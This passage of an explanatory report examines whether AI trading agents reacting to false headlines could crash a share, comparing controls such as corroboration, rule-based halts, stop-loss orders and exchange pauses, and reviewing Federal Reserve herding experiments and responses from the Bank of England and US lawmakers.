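| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Rule-based halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
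| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Corroboration worked perfectly against the headline but did not help when agents reacted to prices. It also has to work at nearly every firm, because when it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only the source's name would probably have let all four real hoaxes through, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

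The rule-based halt did best overall, but it also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. The Gemini agents were halted more often because their own trades moved the price more. A firm can reduce false halts by requiring a sharper fall. It should also make the rule respond to rises, since the version in the study reacts only to falls and the false tariff report of 2025 sent prices up.

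The exchange pause never started in the 300 runs with the false SEC report and 200 or 400 agents. Its price band is based on a five-minute average, which falls along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then (1 × 100 + 4 × 96) ÷ 5 = $96.80, and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% but is still just inside the band. In the crash that began elsewhere, the pause started about twice per run, but the agents still made the fall deeper.

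American exchanges also halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The study did not simulate this, and a crash in one share would hardly move the index.

### Halting an agent or selling its position

In the simulation, a stop-loss order and a limit that halts the agent had opposite effects, though they seem equally prudent and can use the same 3% threshold.

Suppose many clients bought a share at $100 and have stop-loss orders at $97. When the price reaches $97, the first orders sell and push it to $96.50. That triggers more orders, whose sales trigger others, so f rises above 1. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, stop-loss orders caused the price to fall by more than half. Adding the rule-based halt did not help when the crash began elsewhere, because the stop-loss sales bypassed it. By contrast, a limit that halts the agent lowers f, because it removes a seller when the market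 has too many.

A stop-loss order can still be useful for one client in a large market, because a single sale barely moves the price. The danger comes when thousands of these orders are set at similar prices. Real investors have bought at many different prices, so their orders would probably not trigger as close together as in this example. Even so, a broker should avoid giving every agent the same automatic selling rule.

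Halting agents can trap clients in a falling share when the bad news is true. The researchers tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This result addresses the concern well for a single piece of bad news, but less well for a company whose value keeps falling for days, so clients need to be able to sell by hand while their agents are halted.

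### What one simulated share cannot show

The agent counts in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* are for a thinly traded share, in which selling $12 million over ten minutes moves the price 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is only 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September, but those customers would all have to own the same share and let their agents sell it without approval. The simulation assumes every agent owns the share, which makes a crash easier to cause than it would be in practice.

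Other simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders know that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. In a real panic, buyers may doubt the true value and wait. With half as many value traders, the crash that started elsewhere reached 31.6% with 400 agents, compared with 18.4% without agents.

The simulated market had only one share, so it also cannot show losses spreading to other companies or investors moving their money there. The agents could not look anything up, but a real agent might search for confirmation before selling. The researchers estimated the models' behaviour from nine answers in each situation, so some results are uncertain. When they allowed for this, the ordinary sale became a crash in 40% to 100% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. The headline result is more certain, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. In a smaller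 check, Luna itself made each agent's decision as the simulated price moved, and 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs.

The study therefore provides good evidence about the mechanism and which controls interrupt it, but it does not estimate how likely such a crash is in a real market.

### Experiments in which agents herded less than people

Work at the Federal Reserve seems to suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with four language models an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals in London. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees what earlier participants did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding means ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority.

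In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding never pays. In the second, the price adjusts slowly and herding can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a later presentation of the same work, break down the decisions:

| Decision | Professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
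| First version: followed own signal | 46% | 61% | – |
| First version: herded | 5% | 0% | – |
| Second version: followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Second version: herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models avoided herding mostly because they ignored other traders, even when those traders' actions were informative. In one case, four earlier participants had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal meant a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

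A better estimate also uses the earlier trades. In this game, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same number. A bad signal multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.7:

odds = 2.26^(4 − 1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 4.9, a probability of about 83%

The expected value is therefore 83, well above the price, so buying with the herd was the profitable choice. When the researchers told the models in which situations herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit roughly quadrupled. Firms will tune their agents to make money, so the agents banks deploy may behave more like those in the last column.

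The Federal Reserve result and the simulated crashes are compatible because they concern different situations. Hansen and Lee gave each model its own signal and let participants trade one at a time. In the crash simulation, all the agents received the same headline and acted within minutes. Agents that rely only on their own information will not copy other traders, but if they all have the same information, they will all sell anyway. Economists call this spurious herding, and by Hansen and Lee's definition, the agents that sold on the false SEC report did not herd.

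Hansen and Lee say they did not try to simulate a realistic market, and the models they used are now old. In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official took a similarly mixed view, saying that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

Newer work suggests that the outcome depends on which agents are in the market and what each of them knows. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that models trade an asset very differently from one another, and suggests that earlier results may have been calmer because researchers had tested so few kinds of agent. In an ECB working paper on when investors withdraw their money, agents built on different models formed different beliefs about what others would do, but became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal.

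According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether agents become more alike when markets are under stress. DeepSeek's answers in the FARSIGHT tests hint that some do, since the model sold consistently only after large falls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also argues that using different models does not remove the risk if agents interact through the same environment, which is consistent with the mixed-model runs.

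### What authorities are doing

The Bank of England has been the most active in public. Besides the simulations described earlier, it is working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, Insurance Journal reports. In a June speech, its deputy governor warned that agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding the same way to the same signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), also called on central banks to adapt fast and cooperate globally. The Bank is also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

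By October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the whole committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

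A useful stress test would need at least two rounds. The supervisor could send the same false headline and price history to test copies of many firms' agents and collect the orders they would place. It would then calculate how far those orders would move the price, send the new price back, and collect the next orders. A one-round test would find agents that sell in response to the headline, but it would miss those that sell because the price has fallen and most of the damage from stop-loss orders.

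In the United States, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June 2026 about brokers that let customers' agents trade. They asked whether the SEC had evaluated the risk that agents with similar training data or goals might herd or increase volatility. They also asked about agents that act on outdated or manipulated information or on social-media rumours. Other questions covered whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, order-size limits and trade approval, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

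The members wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The SEC could act soonest on the questions about safeguards, because brokers already have to set limits on orders and could report which of those limits apply to customers' agents.

### What a single firm can control

A firm can decide how its own agents behave. It can require corroboration, use a rule that does not involve the model to halt agents, spread their decisions over time and avoid identical stop-loss orders. It can also limit total sales of one share across all its clients, just as it limits total purchases.

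The example broker is small, but its agents alone could cause the crash in the simulation if 400 of its 20,000 clients each owned 300 shares of the company. A cap of $1 million an hour on net sales of any one share would limit the agents to selling 33 of these clients' $30,000 positions in the first hour.

Twelve brokers with the same cap could each sell 33 positions within the first four minutes without exceeding it. Together they would sell almost as many shares as the 400 agents that caused a crash in every run. A rule-based halt has the same weakness if only some firms use it. If it covered half of the 400 agents, the other 200 could still cause a crash in most runs.

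A broker may also hesitate to slow its agents because its clients would sell later than everyone else's if the news were true. But those clients would often do better by waiting, even if no other firm waited. The first few sellers gain from being fast, but the average investor in the simulation did not, because most of the agents sold after the price had fallen too far.

No broker can see how many agents at other firms hold the same share, which models they use or when they will next decide whether to trade. Exchanges see the orders but usually not the software behind them. A supervisor could ask brokers to mark orders placed by agents and report which model and news feed each agent used. It could then find shares in which many agents depend on the same source and set lower caps for those shares before a false headline appears.
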